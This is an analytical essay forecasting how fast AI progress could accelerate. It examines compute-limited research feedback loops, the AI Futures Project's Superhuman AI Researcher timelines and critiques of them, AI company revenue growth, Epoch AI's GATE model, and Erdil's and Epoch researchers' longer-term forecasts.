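Even if a company runs thousands of AI researchers, its progress could still depend on how many experiments it has the compute to run. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for work other than final training runs, and much of that work was experiments. Researchers who think ten times as fast will soon lack the chips to test all their ideas.

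How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Suppose the two contribute equally to research at first, and then AI multiplies labour while the compute for experiments stays fixed. If they are perfect substitutes, research effort is their average. If they are partial substitutes, it might be their geometric mean. If they are poor substitutes, it might be their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two.

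| How well labour replaces experiments | Research effort with 10x the labour | Research effort with 100x the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5.5x | 51x |
| Partly | 3.2x | 10x |
| Poorly | 1.8x | 2.0x |

In the bottom row, even unlimited labour would at most double research effort. Under these conditions, a software loop could start strongly and then stall as experiments became scarce.

Researchers don't know which row is closest to reality. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive, partly because it's unclear whether researchers need larger experiments as training runs grow. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would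 progress with twice as much of either.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. By this estimate, the improvement in AI since GPT-5.2 is worth about 43% more compute. This suggests that AI can replace some experiments, but it doesn't show whether a hundred times as much AI labour could replace nearly all of them.

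The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, design smaller tests and stop failed runs earlier. AI researchers call this skill research taste. Doubling what a company learns from each experiment would help it about as much as doubling its compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes in its model that a researcher three standard deviations above the median learns 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. If that pattern continued beyond the human range, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would learn about 50 times as much. Nobody knows whether it would continue, and a small experiment can mislead even a very good researcher about what works at large scale.

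The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, also relies on the fact that better algorithms have supplied about half of AI progress since 2020. So if compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress sped up tenfold, overall progress would be five times as fast. But the largest known algorithmic gains became valuable only as training runs grew. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, they add nothing until the company gets more chips.

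AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until AI can help with the other part. Some gains are also limited. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, no researcher can improve it more than twofold. The paper therefore considers temporary "growth spurts" likely. Even a temporary spurt could be large enough to carry AI past important milestones.

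### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The most prominent case that the loop will become strong very soon comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that the new date for superintelligence was about 2034.

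The dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. An August update from the project changed little.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in response to METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They inferred that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Taking METR's 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives almost the same number (2^0.8 = 1.74). They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. An earlier grading by the group, cited by Second Thoughts, had put AI's help to researchers at only 17% of what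 the scenario predicted for that time.

The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update uses several methods to estimate when this point will arrive.

| Method | When it predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
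| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software can sustain the loop by itself | 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

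The July date in the fourth row assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, which makes its recent rise steeper.

All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%.

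The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on Anthropic's own reports, METR's findings or both. The estimate in the last row is the least reliable. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November, so the estimate rests on the few unusual runs that match it. It also treats METR's central guess as certain, although AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x at the low end of METR's range. When the group also required the runs to show 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from there to 1.7x is slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

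The authors don't yet know why their model was wrong. They considered different parameter values and structural changes, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations is the effect of coding AI that falls just short of the Automated Coder. That would fit their past revisions, since the December model had assumed less help from AI at that stage.

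### Objections to the forecast

Tadepalli has become steadily less comfortable with what people conclude from METR's findings. He argues that AI could become superhuman at AI research without soon becoming superhuman at everything else. To learn medicine, management or law, it may need data that AI companies can't produce by running more experiments on their own computers. METR studied only AI research, so its evidence doesn't show how quickly superhuman ability in AI research would lead to superhuman ability in other fields.

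This objection does not affect the forecast for a SAR, but it considerably weakens the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI. AI research has much in common with the fields where AI has improved fastest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, compares it to mathematics, where persistence and a huge capacity for work have let AI solve problems that people could not. Much white-collar work lacks the quick ways to check an answer that those fields have.

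Tadepalli also thinks METR may have credited AI with gains that came from more experiments, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the compute for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, so Tadepalli expects the extra compute to explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help does.

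If progress doubled and extra experiments contributed a factor of 1.24, other causes would still account for a factor of about 1.6. For experiments to explain half the acceleration on a log scale, Anthropic would need about three times as much compute for them as its earlier trend implied. Still, any part of the acceleration that came from extra chips would be hard to sustain once compute growth slows.

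The third objection concerns how much AI helps each researcher. Tadepalli had assumed in an earlier article that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, in order to explain METR's result mostly by AI's help. He now considers that speed-up implausible. In Greenblatt's model, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up frontier AI. Answers to OpenAI's survey imply a speed-up of only 1.3x for each researcher and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall progress.

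The survey probably understates AI's help, because it compares the best current AI with GPT-5.2. Researchers already relied on AI when GPT-5.2 came out, and METR's baseline period ended before then. The true figure is likely well above 1.3x, and Tadepalli expects the same of the overall effect, but that doesn't make a sevenfold figure plausible.

His fourth piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Many people, including him, had stopped considering it a leading developer, partly because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead by using better internal models. Google's newest Gemini models have closed much of the publicly visible gap, even though its published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR reports about Anthropic. So AI's help with research does not yet seem to determine which company leads. It could still be speeding up all of them,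 and a developer can catch up by other means.

Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts rest on trends that don't match OpenAI's and Google's records of real research tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts much more of the update but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility.

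Mowshowitz's position fits the evidence better than the update does. METR's findings make a SAR before 2029 considerably more likely than it looked in August, but a forecast for 2027 also depends on the recent acceleration continuing through at least one more year of research, including parts of that research that AI doesn't yet do well.

### Why the order of events matters

The timing of a strong software loop matters as much as its strength. The next table assumes that compute grows 4x a year at first and 2x a year later, and that methods improve 3.5x a year without AI's help. The figures give the overall pace of progress relative to the pace before compute slows and without AI's help.

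| Pace with AI's help before compute growth falls | Afterwards, if methods keep improving as fast | Afterwards, if improvement in methods also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 1.7 | 1.44 | 0.85 |

If AI has already raised the pace by a factor of 1.7 and better methods don't depend on extra chips, progress after compute growth slows would be slower than just before, but still faster than in 2024 or 2025. If improvement in methods halves along with compute growth, even a 1.7-fold boost wouldn't quite preserve the 2024 and 2025 pace. With only a 1.1-fold boost, progress slows in either case.

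The table holds AI's help constant, but it would probably change. If the loop becomes self-sustaining while developers are still adding chips quickly, AI's help would keep growing after compute growth slows. The pace could then rise above 1.44 until experiments or some other input ran short. Developers would also enter the slowdown with large stocks of chips for their AI researchers to use.

If AI still contributes little to AI research when compute growth slows, its contribution would grow more slowly because models would improve more slowly. The number of experiments researchers could run would also rise by less each year, and AI systems doing research would compete with those experiments for the same chips. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar feature. In a reply to a reader about an earlier forecast, the group explained that growth in compute and staff slows in the model's later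 years, which spreads the later dates over many more years. If AI can't take over most AI research before about 2030, it may therefore take much longer to do so than current trends imply.

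## When would AI's economic returns speed up AI progress?

If AI can't keep advancing AI research with a fixed supply of chips, progress will depend on funding for more chips. AI revenue already provides part of that funding. It would speed up progress, rather than just sustain the present pace, only if each round of spending earned a higher return than the last, paid back sooner, or bought much cheaper chips.

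### How AI's earnings turn into better AI

The economic feedback loop has five links. In the last, AI and robots would help build chip factories, power stations and more robots.

| Link | Delay | Does it operate yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay a new model to do work | Weeks to months in programming, years where firms have to reorganise | Yes, mostly in programming and other office work |
| Revenue and investment pay for compute | Little or none, because investors pay in advance | Yes |
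| Companies turn the money into working chips | About 0.5 years to buy chips, 1–3 for data centres and power, 4–5 for a new chip factory | Yes |
| Developers turn compute into a better model | About 0.5 to 1 year, including testing | Yes |
| AI and robots speed up construction and manufacturing | Unknown, probably years | Barely |

The construction delays are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025, and the other delays are rough estimates. If an AI company spent a dollar it earned in late 2026 on renting existing chips, that dollar could contribute to a better model within a year. If the dollar went into a new chip factory instead, the resulting model would appear in late 2031 or 2032.

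Anthropic's accounts show the first four links. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion over the same period. Revenue per dollar of this spending therefore tripled, from about $0.58 to $1.77. Some of the compute goes to research and training, so part of the gain may come from using a larger share of the chips to serve customers.

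The return then fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If a company with revenue as its only funding spent all of it on compute at a return of $1.72, its spending would grow 1.72x over the years it took each round of compute to earn revenue. Each dollar also buys about 1.5x as much computing as it did a year earlier.

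| Wait before new compute earns revenue | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.72x | 2.6x |
| 2 years | 1.31x | 2.0x |
| 5 years | 1.11x | 1.7x |

Even if it paid no salaries, a company as successful as Anthropic would need to complete the whole cycle in about a year to match the 2.5x yearly growth in worldwide chip sales from revenue alone. The growth rate in each row is also constant, because the loop doesn't accelerate growth while the return and the wait stay the same.

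Investors fill the gap by paying in advance. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and another $26 billion from business partners. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes the public offering as a record. Some of this money goes back to the companies that invested it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google on cloud computing. These arrangements can finance data centres, but they don't show that customers will pay to use them.

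The last link is the one that could shorten the waits, but Epoch AI calls this very speculative.

### Epoch's model of the whole loop

Epoch AI has simulated the loop with its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). The paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three parts. The first converts investment in chips, factories and research into effective compute, with diminishing returns to research and extra costs for expanding quickly. The second converts effective compute into automation, where more training compute lets AI do a wider range of tasks and more compute for running models supplies more "digital workers" to do them. The third combines those workers with human labour, machinery and natural resources to produce economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

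A single imaginary planner divides the world's output between investment and consumption. The planner tries to maximise the value of consumption over time and, in the standard version of the model, knows in advance how much compute is needed for automation.

With the standard settings, the best plan is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that this result comes mostly from how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, reaching it six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion. The planner therefore invests enormous sums long before AI earns much.

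Economists who doubt that AI will cause very fast growth often point out that the tasks AI can't do limit the gain from those it can. GATE represents this with a number, ρ, which it sets at −0.65. In a simplified version with labour as the only input, suppose AI can do a fraction f of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by at most:

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

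Automating 30% of tasks would raise output to as much as 2.5 times its current level, and automating half would raise it to as much as 5.8 times. If displaced workers stopped working rather than moving to other tasks, the limits would be 1.7 and 2.9 times. Reaching 2.5 times is enough for five years of growth at 20% a year. This helps explain why economic growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year once it can do around 50–70%, a result that surprised Potlogea and Ho.

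Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. They call its standard results "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To make the model more realistic, they assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, but this barely changed the first year's investment. When they also assumed that investors faced a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. That is still about 40 times the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies spent on all capital investment in 2025. They can't identify the main reason for the remaining difference, but they mention future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to act on unusual forecasts.

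Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, points to another unrealistic assumption, that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. It advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Epoch's essay on lead times calls the $25 trillion figure dubious and notes that GATE does not explicitly include the time it takes to build data centres, power plants and factories.

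Those missing delays matter most for the timing of an acceleration. GATE makes rapid expansion costly, but a new chip factory can't be built in a month at any price. The model may also underestimate the acceleration, since it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI and any runaway software loop. Its more useful result is that the economic loop could become strong well before AI can do everything.

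Actual investors seem to expect something much more modest. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer these expectations from technology companies' spending. In their model, the increase in investment projected through 2027 makes sense if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That figure is an estimate of how much success the spending requires, and the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match.

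### Erdil's case for a slower climb

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in April 2025 that full automation of remote work was probably about 20 years away. He doubted that the software loop would take off, because AI research needs experiments and real-world data as well as clever researchers. He thought a broader economic acceleration was quite plausible, but only after AI had automated much of the economy. On this view, when the acceleration starts would depend on how fast AI's paid work grows.

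Erdil's target was the total wages of everyone who could work remotely. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the world figure would be roughly $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer remote jobs.

He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia had been adding a roughly constant $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

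Erdil considered the first path too fast and the second much too slow. When revenue grows by a constant amount each year, its percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. He chose a path on which the growth rate falls by about 30% per doubling. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, or about ten doublings. Adjusted for inflation, its revenue has doubled at most twice since then.

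If the growth rate falls 30% with each doubling and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 8.6 months and the seventh takes more than four years. All seven take 13 years, compared with 3.5 years without the slowdown. The table applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $150 billion in autumn 2026.

| Combined run rate | If it keeps doubling every six months | If the growth rate falls 30% per doubling |
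|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | spring 2027 | spring 2027 |
| $600 billion | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| $1.2 trillion | spring 2028 | early 2029 |
| $2.4 trillion | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| $4.8 trillion | spring 2029 | mid-2032 |
| $9.6 trillion | late 2029 | mid-2035 |
| $19 trillion | spring 2030 | late 2039 |

The two paths barely differ for the next year, so current revenue is weak evidence of which one the industry is on. With an initial doubling time of one year, which is closer to the Nvidia trend that Erdil used, the slower path would take 26 years.

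The weakest part of this argument is its revenue target, which assumes that customers will pay AI companies as much as they now pay the workers. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the industry could automate all remote work with $2 trillion of revenue, which even the slower path reaches by about 2030. Erdil expects AI to be expensive at first, because harder tasks take more computing and AI's cost advantage shrinks as it moves beyond the tasks that suit it best. Nvidia's revenue is also a flawed measure, because it reflects what companies spend on AI rather than the revenue AI generates.

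Erdil supported his date with an estimate of the computing power that automation would need. He puts the human brain at about 1e15 operations a second, or roughly 1e25 for everyone in the world, and expects AI to need at least as much as the workers it replaces. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4e21 in late 2024, which is 2,500 times less than the world total for brains. If AI computing power grows 2.5x a year, it will match all human brains around mid-2033. If growth falls to 1.5x a year after 2029, the date moves to about 2038. Slower growth in computing power would therefore also delay the automation that could speed it up again. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and a tenfold error would move the 2033 date by about two and a half years.

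### How revenue has grown since then

AI company revenue has so far grown much faster than Erdil's curve suggests. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and, according to its finance chief, over $20 billion in 2025. In August 2026, The Business Times reported a figure of just over $40 billion. In September, Axios reported about $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Such a large rise within seven weeks would be very unusual, so the two reports may use different definitions, or one may be wrong.

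Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts in such a filing, but usually not the quarterly ones or the run rates. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Before the filing, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that accounting rules might make the official revenue look quite different from the run rates Anthropic had announced. But third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to $68 billion a year, in line with the run rates for that period.

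| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | $87 million to $1 billion | 3.3 months |
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 3.8 months |
| January to late May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | 2.1 months |
| Late May to October 2026 | $47 billion to $81 billion | 6.5 months |

The 2024 figures come from InterCapital, an investment site. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* gives those for the end of 2025 and May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports the October figure, which Anthropic itself stated.

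Anthropic's revenue growth rate has roughly halved over nearly ten doublings. It fell by about 9% per doubling, which is far less than Erdil's 30%. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from about $7 billion at the end of 2024 to $29 billion a year later and about $150 billion in October 2026. If it had followed Erdil's curve, starting from a six-month doubling, it would have reached only about $43 billion. Even if OpenAI's revenue were still $40 billion, the combined total would be almost three times the figure from Erdil's curve.

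This comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because young companies can grow very fast by taking market share, and he was describing the whole industry. But chip spending hasn't followed the straight line that worried him either. Wachter and Wachter cite forecasts that the five largest US technology companies will roughly double their capital spending in 2026.

The most recent figures fit Erdil's view better. Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third, so growth that quarter was slower than linear. The run rate then rose by $10 billion in October alone, after rising by at most $6 billion over August and September together. The July figure used there, a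 reported $65 billion or more, also comes from an unnamed source.

A chip shortage may explain part of the third-quarter slowdown. Anthropic bought expensive compute at short notice, which a company with spare capacity would not do. Competition also contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Lower prices may bring in more business later, but they pass the benefits of better AI to customers and leave AI companies with less to spend on chips.

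Anthropic's contracts imply that its revenue will keep growing, but much more slowly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion through 2045, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $451.6 billion of that is due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. If compute earns the same return as in the third quarter, that spending would correspond to revenue of about $180 billion a year, a little over twice the present run rate.

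Investors have also allowed for a large slowdown. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from $81 billion would take growth of 50–60% a year. If Anthropic followed Erdil's curve from a six-month doubling, its revenue would pass $1 trillion by mid-2030. Anthropic's shares have since sold at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, including stock options, so their buyers presumably expect somewhat more revenue than PitchBook's range.

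### Whether customers produce more

AI revenue can grow for a while without much effect on customers' own output. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). AI revenue has grown far faster because existing users are buying much more. Customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. If Anthropic's total revenue is 13 times as high, those customers account for roughly two-thirds of it.

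McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That figure could miss real progress, because it measures how many companies see an effect, not how large the effect is. A company whose gain rose from 0.1% to 5% of profit would count the same in both years. But if AI were already transforming ordinary business, more companies should have started to notice some effect.

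AI has the most customers in programming, where the gap between activity and output is easier to see. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). On a log scale, the increase in releases was only about a quarter of the increase in activity. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. Some of the extra code may also improve existing products, which a count of releases wouldn't show.

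A 30% rise in releases would be a large gain for most technologies, and firms often need years to reorganise around a new tool. These results are therefore weak evidence about AI's eventual effect on the economy, but better evidence that AI companies' current revenue may not last. A customer that spends nine times as much on AI as last year will eventually want to see the benefit in its profits. If customers cut back, AI companies will still owe much of what they have promised to pay for compute, since many of Anthropic's commitments are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use.

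Lagging output also delays the last step in the loop, in which AI speeds up the construction of infrastructure such as power stations. AI companies can buy chips with revenue from code that nobody downloads, but this step requires AI to help people finish physical projects sooner.

### The revenue needed after 2030

Capital spending on AI worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, several times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors and the cloud companies' other businesses still pay for most of it. They probably could not keep doing so through the 2030s if spending kept growing at its current rate.

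The next table shows what it would take to keep purchases of computing power growing 2.5x a year, with capital spending rising 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027. It spreads the cost of each year's chips and buildings over five years, so the cost in any one year is about 45% of that year's spending. It also assumes AI companies need $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of that cost, as in Anthropic's third quarter. The last column continues the slower path from the earlier table.

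| Year | Capital spending | Revenue needed | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic if their growth slows as on Erdil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 2032 | $14 trillion | $11 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| 2033 | $24 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.9 trillion |

World output was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. By 2033, AI companies would need revenue equal to 16% of that, about as much as Erdil estimates the world pays for all remote work. Capital spending alone would take a fifth. The revenue estimate leaves out electricity, interest and the profits of data-centre owners, which would raise the revenue needed. It also leaves out other companies' AI revenue and what firms such as Google earn by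 using AI in existing products, which would help cover the costs.

Even if revenue stayed on the slower path, compute growth would slow only moderately. Revenue on that path grows about 35% a year between 2030 and 2033. If spending grew at the same rate and chips kept getting cheaper as fast as they do now, compute would grow about 2x a year. This is faster than the 1.5x that 80,000 Hours considers possible once chip factories and power stations limit growth. So in the early 2030s, the pace of building them could limit compute growth more than revenue does, unless revenue collapses first.

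GATE's threshold of 30% of tasks lets us roughly estimate when the economic loop could speed up progress. At present wages, 30% of the world's work costs about $15 trillion a year. AI revenue would reach that level in early 2030 if it kept doubling every six months, and around 2038 on the slower path. If AI work were priced at a fifth of workers' wages, the same work would bring in $3 trillion a year. Revenue would reach that level at the end of 2028 on the faster path and in early 2031 on the slower one.

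Even the earliest of these dates is probably too early for AI progress to speed up, because AI could be able to do most work before it has taken that work over, and much of the remaining work is physical. New chip factories would then take another four to five years, unless automation had already shortened the wait. Together, these estimates suggest that economic returns would speed up AI progress between the early 2030s and the early 2040s. This could happen sooner if investors saw broad automation coming and started building before the revenue arrived.

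## What do researchers at Epoch AI expect?

Researchers at Epoch AI have made forecasts for most of this sequence, from the growth of compute up to 2030 to the point where AI's earnings speed up progress again. Their dates differ by decades. Apart from one formal report, these are individuals' forecasts. Posts in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, carry a notice that they reflect their authors' views, which Epoch doesn't necessarily endorse. Most of the forecasts also date from 2025, before METR's study of Anthropic and before AI revenue grew as much as it has.

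### If the trends continue to 2030

Epoch AI published its formal report, *AI in 2030*, in September 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned it, though Epoch states that the conclusions are its authors' own. *AI in 2030* extends past trends unless its authors saw an obvious reason for them to stop. They found no compelling reason why training compute could not keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030, and thought it probably would. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025, and the computers to train one would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP.

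Based on Epoch's own figures, this would probably be difficult. A leading training run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted. Epoch expected that capacity to grow 2.3x a year, or about 64-fold in five years. A run of the same length but 1,000 times larger would then occupy about 39% of the world's capacity. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI chips, and they needed many of them to serve customers.

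According to the report, the trend could break if investors or governments change course, chips or electricity run short, or AI automates much of AI research. Automating research could make progress faster than the report predicts. Epoch treats better algorithms mainly as a product of growing compute, but calls this a key uncertainty.

To predict AI's effects on science, Epoch extrapolated benchmark results in software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather forecasting. It expected that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Desk-based research would gain the most. Drug development would gain much less by then, because any drug that completes clinical trials and is approved by 2030 is already in development.

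Epoch's forecast for mathematics already looks cautious. Epoch gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. A year later, AI had begun to help solve long-standing open problems. Epoch meant its forecast as a minimum, so better results don't contradict it. But they illustrate why Epoch declined to use the same method to predict when general intelligence will arrive, which it defines as AI that can do any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Forecasters can't extend a trend for abilities that haven't started to improve, and benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI.

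### Slower growth after 2030

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, looked further ahead in *Forecasting AI progress until 2040*, an episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* released on 4 September 2025. They considered calling the result Epoch's default model, but noted that their colleagues might not agree. It is a "modal" forecast, meaning they chose the outcome that seemed most likely at each step.

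Edelman expected growth in training compute to fall below 5x a year within about two years, and thought the slowdown had probably already begun because developers no longer gained much by making training runs longer. Released models would show the effect about a year later. The pair expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 1e29 FLOP. They called this a thousand times more than current runs, but it is only 200 times more than the 5e26 FLOP of the largest runs of 2025. Growth of 2.9x a year would reach it, and the run would need about 8% of the world's capacity, compared with 39% for a run a thousand times larger than those of 2025.

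With that much compute, they expected AI to do simple computer tasks reliably and write most or all code. They also thought it would probably have done most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics. They disagreed about what programmers would do, though Epoch AI's transcript doesn't label most of the speakers. One expected engineers to review most AI-written code, while the other thought the code would contain so few mistakes that people would stop reading it carefully. They agreed that AI companies could earn several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030, and one of them thought this could raise economic growth from about 2% a year to 4%.

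Sevilla and Edelman expected progress to slow after 2030 but not stop. Edelman's rough model assumes that investors put about ten times AI's current revenue into infrastructure each year, and that each tenfold increase in scale takes a year longer than the one before. The first assumption fits 2026 fairly well, when capital spending approached $1 trillion and revenue from the leading models was between $100 billion and $150 billion a year. The second is a simple version of the argument in Epoch's lead-time essay. Sevilla and Edelman also assumed that better algorithms depend on large experiments, so if compute grew a tenth as fast, algorithms would improve a tenth as fast.

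Even with this slowdown, they expected AI to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person by 2034 or 2035. One of them arrived at 2034 by reasoning that the step from today's models to those of 2030 would be roughly as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that another 100-fold increase in compute might be enough for the remaining tasks.

That date is hard to reconcile with the rest of their forecast. A 100-fold increase between 2030 and 2034 requires growth of 3.2x a year, so growth would speed up slightly rather than slow down from the 2.9x a year that leads to 1e29 FLOP. By Edelman's rule, the fourth and fifth tenfold increases would take four and five years, so AI would reach this level around 2039. At the 1.5x a year in 80,000 Hours' scenario, it would take until about 2041. Better algorithms could bring the date forward, but not if they depend on compute as closely as the pair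 assume. The other speaker gave 2035, with a 90% confidence interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050.

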